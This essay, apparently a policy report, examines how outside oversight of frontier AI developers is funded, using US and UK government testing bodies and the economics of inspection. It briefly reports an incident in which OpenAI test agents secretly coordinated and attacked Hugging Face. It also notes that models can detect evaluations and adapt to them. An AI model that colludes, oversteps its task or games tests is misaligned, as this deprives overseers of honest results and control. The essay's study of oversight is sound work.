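# Paying for Oversight of AI Developers: Testers, Auditors, Regulators and Watchdogs

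## Why oversight may depend on who is paid, and how much

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and they do much of the safety testing of their own products. Outside oversight means checks by other people, who may test a model, review a company's safety records, enforce a law, or publish something a company would rather keep quiet. This work takes staff and computing time, which somebody has to pay for. Whether oversight works may depend on who pays, how much, and what the people doing the checking gain or lose by reporting a fault.

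The people who oversee AI developers have quite different powers. Evaluators run tests, called evaluations, of what a model can do or how it behaves. They can find out that a model will help with a cyberattack, but they can't order anyone to fix it, and they often see only what the developer agrees to show. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, usually with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits cover training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, so that the auditor judges the company and not just one model. It sets out four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first. At the fourth, which nobody can yet carry out, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

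A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties, but it may lack technical staff who know what to demand. A watchdog is a campaign group, research group or news outlet that scrutinises companies without official powers. It can publish without anyone's permission, but it works mostly from public information and leaks. Some government bodies test models rather than regulate companies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US AI testing centre (CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, so testing can do some good even without legal force.

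### The argument

The case for treating money as central runs roughly like this:

1. Checking a frontier developer is skilled and costly work.
2. Most of the benefit goes to the public and not to whoever pays for the check, so too little checking gets done.
3. The people best able to do it can earn more at the developers.
4. Those who pay the checkers may want good news from them.
5. So oversight will fail unless someone funds it and rewards honest findings.

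An incident from July 2026 shows how much money and work an investigation can take. OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Depp's *Certified Uncertain*, the investigation took six days on site and about $400,000 in donated credits for running AI models, and it covered some 1,300 long transcripts. The investigators had to hand much of the reading to other AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable, and they reached only a preliminary answer about this one incident.

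The second premise is somewhat overstated, because a developer that submits to an audit does get some benefit from it. Brundage and colleagues mention the trust of business customers, easier insurance, useful evidence in court and faults caught before they become expensive. But a company can't charge all the strangers it protects from harm, and a careful company bears costs that a careless rival doesn't. Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible developers could be at a disadvantage if only some developers accept audits.

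On the fourth premise, the usual worry is the client-pays arrangement, in which the party being checked chooses and pays its checker. When auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping", and they point out that the bias can be unconscious. Because developers submit to evaluation voluntarily, even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with them if it wants to see the next model. Auditors also have reason to be cautious because they have far less capital than the companies they audit, and a company might sue if its share price fell after a critical report. An auditor could therefore rationally turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion would be most useful.

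### What developers spend

The third premise is about pay, and the figures are unusually good because Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September 2026, including some unusual items, such as a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter expenses averaged about $190 million a day, so the £66 million of annual funding that Brundage and colleagues give for AISI would cover roughly half a day.

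OpenAI operates on a similar scale. It spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Roughly $19 billion of this went on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Spending has accelerated since. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn counts only the cash spent beyond what comes in, so total spending is higher. In July, OpenAI showed investors a planned computing bill of $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

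Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives an average cost of $106,920 per Anthropic employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers all employees, not only researchers. Share awards made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic's 5,300 staff cost in the quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese news item that relays Business Insider. Without the shares, the average is still around $450,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. For sought-after AI specialists, Kabir puts total annual pay in the seven figures. An extreme case he mentions is a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year.

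No public body is going to match this pay, but it may not have to, since some people will take less money for work they think matters or for the freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues would also draw on academics, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. They favour oversight bodies partly outside government, in part because such bodies can pay more than government scales allow. Still, they estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, which suggests that not many people have so far joined for reasons other than pay.

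The same figures show that the industry could easily afford its own oversight. A levy, which is a compulsory charge on the industry, would pay for oversight without letting a company choose its overseer. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending alone, at the third-quarter rate, would raise about $70 million a year. The hard part is getting the money to overseers without giving developers influence over the oversight.

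### The inspection formula

The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises. Skilled checkers may be scarce and badly paid, and it still wouldn't follow that oversight fails, because a little checking with a heavy penalty behind it might be enough. Economists have a standard way of thinking about this, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey for police, tax auditors and regulators alike. Suppose a precaution costs a developer c, and the penalty for going without it is F. If p is the chance of actually paying the penalty, a developer that cares only about money takes the precaution when

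p × F > c.

For an AI developer, p is the product of four chances:

p = (chance of being tested) × (chance that the test finds the fault) × (chance that someone reports it) × (chance that someone acts on the report).

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so if any one of them is zero, p is zero. For example, even an excellent evaluation deters nothing if the contract forbids publication and no regulator receives the results.

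Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The precaution costs $20 million and the penalty is $100 million.

| Situation | p | Expected penalty | Does the developer take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four chances is one half | 6.25% | $6.25 million | No |
| The same, but every developer is tested | 12.5% | $12.5 million | No |
| Every developer is tested and every fault found | 25% | $25 million | Yes |
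| Each of the four chances is 80% | 41% | $41 million | Yes |

Testing everyone only doubles p. Moderate progress on all four steps raises p much more than perfecting one of them does. A budget spent entirely on more tests may therefore be a poor use of money.

Lawmakers could also raise the penalty and leave p unchanged. In the first row, a fine a little above $320 million would be enough, and writing a bigger number into a law costs almost nothing. But officials may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine, which lowers the last of the four chances, and no fine makes up for a catastrophe. A fine also has to be large relative to the developer's spending, and the $100 million in the example is about what Anthropic spends in half a day.

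*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more detailed version for companies that hold personal data. It adds a further loss, L, to the penalty, F, so that a company complies when the cost of doing so is less than p × (F + L). In its worked example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a defect in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given defect is then 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. It concludes that better detection and better-chosen targets matter more than extra auditors, partly because automated checks are so cheap to run. The point about detection seems right for frontier AI, but repeated audits are less reassuring there, because a defective control may sit in a company for three years, while developers replace or alter their models within months.

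Real checkers choose how often to inspect, rather than inspecting at the fixed rate assumed so far. Suppose an inspection costs the checker $1 million, catching a violation is worth $5 million to them in pay or reputation, and an inspection always finds any violation. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than one developer in five is cutting corners. In the simplest model, the two sides settle at the point where one developer in five cuts corners and checkers inspect at a rate of c/F, which is just enough to make developers indifferent between complying and cutting corners. If the fine doubles, half as much inspection keeps developers indifferent, so checkers inspect half as often and one developer in five still cuts corners.

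Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives a version in which an auditor checks an AI system, and there too the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. This considerably strengthens the argument for paying overseers. If catching a violation were worth $10 million to the checker instead of $5 million, the rate of corner-cutting in the example would fall from one in five to one in ten. But people don't behave exactly as the model predicts. Laboratory experiments cited in the paper did find less inspection when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. Other work it cites found that rewarding inspectors can move violations in unexpected directions.

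Regulators' incentive to look for unsafe companies also depends on how the reward is paid. *Both eyes open* (2023) models two schemes for private AI regulators. Under the first, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. This is attractive when unsafe companies are common, but as companies improve, regulators earn less and have less reason to keep looking. Under the second, the government pays every regulator and takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing that the regulator should have caught. Regulators then still have a reason to look when most companies behave well, though even a good regulator can lose the money when companies are unsafe. The government must also be able to find what the regulator missed, so the public still pays for some of the skilled checking.

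### Objections

Some critics think that money makes oversight worse. They worry about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Depp, who writes for the Committee for Justice and opposes licensing of AI models, starts from the economist George Stigler's claim that regulation is often "acquired by the industry". This doesn't require a conspiracy. Companies lobby for rules, or don't oppose them, or learn to use them against rivals, and they have more to gain from capturing a richer and more powerful overseer. The risk of capture is a good reason to care where an overseer's money comes from, but a weaker reason to keep overseers poor, since an investigator who depends on donated computing credits isn't obviously independent either. Brundage and colleagues want a well-funded body to supervise AI auditors, with several sources of funding and a board that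 includes many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

Depp also objects to official checkpoints. No finite set of tests can prove that a model will never misbehave with some new user or tool. Once a government reviewer can say no, he argues, testing turns into licensing. Large developers can spread the fixed cost of compliance over billions of dollars of revenue, but a start-up can't, so the rule protects incumbents from competition. Certification also creates false confidence, because companies advertise it and jurors may take it for a government guarantee. It might even block an injured person's claim under state law. He would prefer that developers test continuously and face ordinary liability for harm.

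Much of this is compatible with paying checkers more. Depp calls independent investigation necessary, and the July incident is his main example of its value. The disagreement is over the fourth chance in the formula. Advocates of regulation want somebody to have the power to act on a bad finding before release, while Depp wants courts and competitors to act afterwards. His approach looks reasonable for harms that are small and easy to trace, but much worse for a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

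A different objection is that people who know how they will be judged start to optimise for the measure, as the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply this observation to AI in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. With AI, they argue, this can happen without any engineer intending it, because test results feed back into development and models can notice that they are being evaluated and adapt. Test questions also leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, and then nobody can tell whether a model answers correctly because it has the ability being tested or because it has seen the questions before.

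In the formula, the chance of finding a fault goes down the longer an evaluator uses the same test, so spending more on that test achieves very little. Gasser and colleagues propose replacing single scores with several different measures, using evaluators with different incentives, regularly reviewing whether a test still measures what it should, and giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date. These remedies cost money too. If Gasser and colleagues are right, oversight needs a permanent research budget as well as money for inspections.

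Finally, some people think budgets matter much less than legal power and access. A well-funded overseer can still see nothing if the developer denies it access. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made part of this case in a call for research proposals from the time of OpenAI's o3 model. It warned that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access, and that tighter security at the developers would make things harder. In the July investigation, METR and Redwood Research ran into such limits even with OpenAI's cooperation. They had no direct access to the main internal model or to some of the infrastructure, according to Depp, and parts of the record were missing. A larger budget would not have filled those gaps, though a legal right to the records might have filled some. That right would also have given the investigators more to read, when they already had more transcripts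 than they could get through themselves.

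## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's testing centre for AI models has had three names since 2023, and the current one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It has about $10 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends in 75 minutes, and it can't compel a developer to do anything. Its problems are largely those of an overseer without enough money. But in 2026 the centre also lost two directors and stopped issuing public reports, and neither is easy to blame on the budget.

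### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped to found the institute, says its consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well and spread common practices on matters such as child safety and biodefence. But he thinks it was a mistake to keep the evaluators outside the companies instead of having them work alongside the developers' engineers. The small team lacked the funding and access to do that.

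In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. Under the statement, the centre would be the industry's main point of contact in government and would test American and foreign models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in foreign systems, help write voluntary standards and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last task is in tension with testing the same companies' products. The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"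 (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

Developers have cooperated voluntarily under all three of the centre's names. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that, early in the second Trump administration, the centre began informal work with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, testing their models for hacking skill and for help with biological or nuclear weapons. A 2026 executive order then set up a process for classified testing. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If five developers each submitted two models a year and each test took the full 30 days, testing would total 300 days a year, a heavy load for a small unit even if other agencies helped.

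Voluntary access can also be patchy. Anthropic's Mythos, released in April 2026, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Weeks later, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still couldn't use it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

### The budget

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mostly because they count different things.

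Congress provided the centre with "up to $10 million" for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). This was a small part of the $55 million that NIST had for AI research and measurement, a figure from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that organised a joint letter asking Congress for more.

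The Institute for Progress uses a baseline of $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. It counts half because the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Both years are now over, so unless the centre has some of the loan left, its funding is back to about $10 million.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested either $27 million or $28 million for the centre, depending on the document. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST officials, shows the centre's budget growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, gives the total as $27 million. It divides the requested $17.0 million increase for NIST's AI work into $16.053 million to expand the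 centre and $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing base. Adding only the expansion to $11 million gives about $27 million, and adding both gives $28 million.

None of this money has arrived. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill that covers NIST on May 13, on a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). Committee work stalled in the Senate, and Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee blamed Senate Democrats. Congress then passed a stopgap funding bill by 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). It became law on September 2 and holds agencies at their 2026 funding levels until December 11, according to the Peterson Foundation, which follows the federal budget. When it took effect, Congress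 had enacted none of the 12 spending bills for 2027. Another stopgap would probably keep the centre at $10 million.

Separate bills would give the centre a permanent basis in law. These bills set out what a body is for and how much Congress may give it, but the money itself must come through a spending bill. The main one is H.R. 9363, from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June. The bill's text, in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration had already requested. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat said they also wanted a higher figure. The *Great American Artificial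 Intelligence Act of 2026*, a wider package drafted by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would also put the centre into law, but it would override many state AI laws, which may make it harder to pass.

The White House publicly agrees that the centre could use more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people with the right skills could easily earn more in industry, so the centre needed to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

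### What the money would buy

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated how much funding the centre needs to do the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited centre, costing $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations for the most serious risks and write some baseline standards. An equipped centre, costing $84 million a year, would do all the jobs in the plan, with wider and more frequent tests, closer work with intelligence agencies and a bigger part in international standards.

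The model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The Institute multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's own accounts, to cover the other internal costs of employing someone. It then adds 10% for further overhead. On top of that subtotal it adds 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing:

$195,200 × 1.8 ≈ $351,000 per employee

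$351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000 per employee, with everything included

Dividing each budget by these two amounts gives a rough headcount.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People, if all of it goes on staff | People, with overhead, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 43 | 33 |
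| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | Limited centre | 74 | 57 |
| $28 million | 2027 request, higher figure | 80 | 61 |
| $84 million | Equipped centre | 239 | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 285 | 219 |

The last column, which includes managers and administrators, is the realistic one. By this estimate, the present appropriation pays for about 22 people, who have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, Chinese models and technical standards. The administration's request would pay for about 60, close to the staff of the limited centre. The White House has in effect asked for the Institute's smaller version, so the dispute is over whether to increase funding from there to $84 million.

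The cost per head seems about right. The 2027 request would provide $16.053 million for 34 new AI posts at NIST, or about $472,000 each, which is within 4% of the Institute's figure. This is reassuring, but the two figures aren't very independent, because both are based on what NIST spends on its staff.

The salary assumption is more doubtful. The Institute uses $195,200 for everyone, which it admits is too much for administrators and too little for senior technical staff. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000. If all the staff earned $290,000 and other costs rose in proportion, $84 million would pay for about 124 people instead of 184. This overstates the reduction, because costs such as rent don't rise with salaries. But $290,000 is well below the $450,000 or so that the average Anthropic employee costs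 before any shares. The centre could offer that much to only 15 people and would have to hire everyone else at ordinary government pay. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment as well.

The Institute also assumes that the tests will last. It allots $24.6 million, its largest item, to building evaluations and standards, and expects the finished tests to run "for many years" before they need major updates, so that staff can later move to other work. This is hard to reconcile with Gasser and colleagues' view that evaluation frameworks need expiry dates. Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the centre, keeps its questions secret because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. If the centre has to keep replacing its tests, those staff will never be free for other work, and $84 million is probably too little.

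The model's allowance for computing may also be too low. At eight per cent, it comes to about $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre and $1.8 million for the limited one. The investigation of the July incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits. If the centres spent their computing money on nothing else, the limited one could afford four such investigations a year and the equipped one about 14.

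The estimate may also be too high. The Institute campaigns for a bigger centre and signed the joint letter to Congress. It based its figures partly on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staff numbers at similar bodies, including the centre's British counterpart, so its statement that $84 million is "on par with peer organizations" does little to confirm the estimate. Other departments with their own weapons experts, such as Energy or Homeland Security, could also do some of the testing.

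Much of the list isn't oversight of American developers. The four groups of tasks cost $52 million in total, excluding support staff, contracts and computing. Building and running evaluations accounts for about three quarters of this, and some of that work concerns Chinese models. The rest goes on hackathons, research partnerships, international standards and coordination with industry. A well-run centre that only checked frontier developers could cost less than $84 million. Doing everything on the list would probably cost more than that, because tests soon go out of date and senior staff are expensive.

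If Congress didn't appropriate the money, the Institute suggests it could come from NIST's laboratory budget, roughly 70% of which managers can move around. But Gates and Szakal put that budget at $843.9 million in 2026 and only $725.4 million in the House committee's version for 2027. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the 2027 figure. Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST. The Institute suggests using it for fellowships and joint projects, while public money continues to fund core work. Even so, AI developers could end up helping to fund the body that tests them, so a rule against donations from companies under test seems sensible.

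The centre already uses private companies to help it build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Officials chose the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The arrangement looks like good value for a unit with so few people. But Scale builds testing systems for public and private customers, so it benefits if the government needs more tests, and one of its executives said that it could "easily" repeat the exercise in any field officials care about.

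### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official said the department had decided on a different direction. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, says in a letter to Lutnick that Burns was four days into the job, and that many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

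Whatever the reason for Burns's removal, pay wasn't the obstacle to employing him. He had worked for two of the richest developers and was willing to take a government salary. His removal has probably made people like him harder to recruit at any salary, because they would be giving up a good position for one that might last less than a week.

Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, lasted three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on July 20. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks. Khanna's letter, citing press reports, says that the White House pushed Fall out. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Arvind Raman, the head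 of NIST, was running it alongside his main job.

### The halt to public reports

According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. In his questions to Lutnick, Khanna cites reports that the centre had been blocked from publishing its assessments of models and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complains that recent evaluations of Chinese models left out their censorship and propaganda, which the centre was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan.

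The halt wasn't total. In July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. DualChem appeared in October, but Scale published it. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the halt. Releasing a finished report costs very little, and $5 million of the increase the administration requested in April was for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

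H.R. 9363 wouldn't require the centre to resume publishing evaluations. The director could choose to publish them, but information that a company supplies couldn't become public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The bill also denies the director any regulatory or enforcement power. These terms encourage voluntary cooperation, since developers would share less if they expected the results to be used against them. But they also mean that the bill's $20 million a year would go almost entirely towards the first two steps of oversight, testing developers and finding faults. The money would do little to make it more likely that a fault becomes public or that anyone acts on it.

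Taylor wants the centre to publish a second set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. One objection is that publishing a test shows attackers what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computers are also public, and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, while a model can learn the answers to a published test. Because the centre has no legal power, Taylor also suggests that federal agencies could refuse to buy AI systems that come without evidence from the public tests. Developers without that evidence would lose federal sales, and the government would not need a new regulator.

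### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

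Critics see a loss of independence and worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology companies, which the administration mostly trusts to police themselves. In September Trump agreed a voluntary safety pact with leading developers, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. A bad test result could therefore embarrass the White House as well as the company. The staff who found the fault would know that the people deciding whether to release the result had a reason to withhold it.

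Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money. This is plausible, since Johnson reports that by July the White House was already relying on the centre to judge which models were a real advance in hacking and other abilities. A finding that reaches the president's advisers directly is more likely to lead to action than one from a small unit inside a measurement laboratory, which is easy to ignore.

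Both readings could be right, because the centre can have influence without being independent. Private reports to powerful people can get a dangerous model fixed if those people want it fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether that is happening unless the centre publishes something, so for now there is more evidence for the fears about independence than for the hopes about influence. The hope for more money is easier to check. About three months after he began helping to manage the centre, Kratsios told Congress that it needed more resources, but its funding was still $10 million in November. Congress may be more to blame for that than he is, and the spending bill that eventually replaces the stopgap will show how hard the White House pushed for more.

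## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but neither has power over developers. This makes AISI a fairly good test of what a government evaluator can achieve with money alone. It has hired skilled people, tested more than 30 models and published some alarming results, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still release the model.

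### The budget

Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. In October of that year the science department, DSIT (2025), listed £66 million for AISI in 2025-26 and then £60 million a year until 2029-30, to "maintain current operations". According to DSIT (2026), AISI's final budget for 2025-26 was about £69 million, so the cut to £60 million was £9 million, or 13%, rather than £6 million.

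A flat budget also buys less each year. If prices rise by 2% a year, which is the Bank of England's target, the 2029-30 budget in 2025-26 prices is

£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ ≈ £55.4 million.

That is 16% below the original £66 million. With 3% inflation it is £53.3 million, or 19% below. AISI's costs may rise faster than general inflation, because it mostly needs people whose pay the developers have been bidding up. If its costs rose by 5% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy a quarter less than £66 million did in 2025-26.

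Maintaining current operations was also an odd aim when models were improving so quickly. The AI minister told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year.

The government has since changed the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the budget to £100 million a year. With 2% annual inflation, the budget in 2029-30 would be worth 40% more than the original £66 million. If AISI got the money sooner, it could grow faster, but it would have to shrink later unless the Treasury provided more funding.

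### Pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. Ordinary civil-service salaries wouldn't attract many of them, so AISI adds a "technical allowance" to each salary. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job in its hacking and autonomy team, gives the full pay scale. The last column uses the advertised pension rate of 28.97% of base salary.

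| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

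The allowance makes up between two fifths and a half of the salary. Because it doesn't count towards the pension, the government saves about £20,000 a year on each person at Level 7.

Someone at the top of AISI's pay scale gets about £167,000 including pension, or $222,000 at $1.33 to the pound. The average Anthropic employee costs the company twice as much before any shares and nearly six times as much with them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AISI because Anthropic's figure includes payroll tax and San Francisco salaries are generally high. But it also compares AISI's best-paid staff with Anthropic's average employee, which makes the gap look smaller.

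AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $193,000, just under the $195,200 at the top of the ordinary US federal scale. That salary is probably more competitive in London, where rival employers pay less.

AISI could probably afford to pay its staff more. A hundred people in the middle of Level 5 would cost about £12.8 million a year in salary and pension, roughly a fifth of a £60 million budget. Raising their salaries by half would cost another £5.5 million plus payroll tax. Politics may limit pay more than the budget does, since it is awkward to pay some officials several times what their colleagues earn.

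AISI offers applicants other things that are hard to get elsewhere. They can work on models before release, publish their research and avoid the pressure to ship a product. They also get priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, a sum that isn't part of AISI's budget. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though the private sector pays more. This is some evidence that an overseer doesn't need to match developers' pay, at least when hiring its first hundred or so people.

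AISI also encourages people to apply if they don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, and says it may be able to hire from any country. But the advertised job requires a security clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years, so a researcher arriving from California could struggle to join the hacking team. AISI tries to hire quickly and reviews applications as they come in. Candidates then face a screening call, a take-home test and three interviews, so the process may still be slow compared with hiring outside government.

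### What the money buys

AISI is best known for testing models before release. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). A government spokesperson said it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, shortly before the public release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Another written answer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) credits AISI with finding many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Ministers tend to praise their own institute, but Brundage and colleagues give it similar credit. The public can't easily check how serious these flaws were or how many the companies left unfixed.

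Some of AISI's spending helps other evaluators. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Shared software looks like particularly good value, because AISI pays for it once and it improves every user's chance of finding a fault.

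AISI also measures how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones. It estimates that the recent gap in hacking ability is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a pre-release test finds a dangerous ability, the gap is roughly how long the government has before people can get the same ability in a model whose safeguards they can remove.

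On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a trial of three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI designed the network with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, and experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

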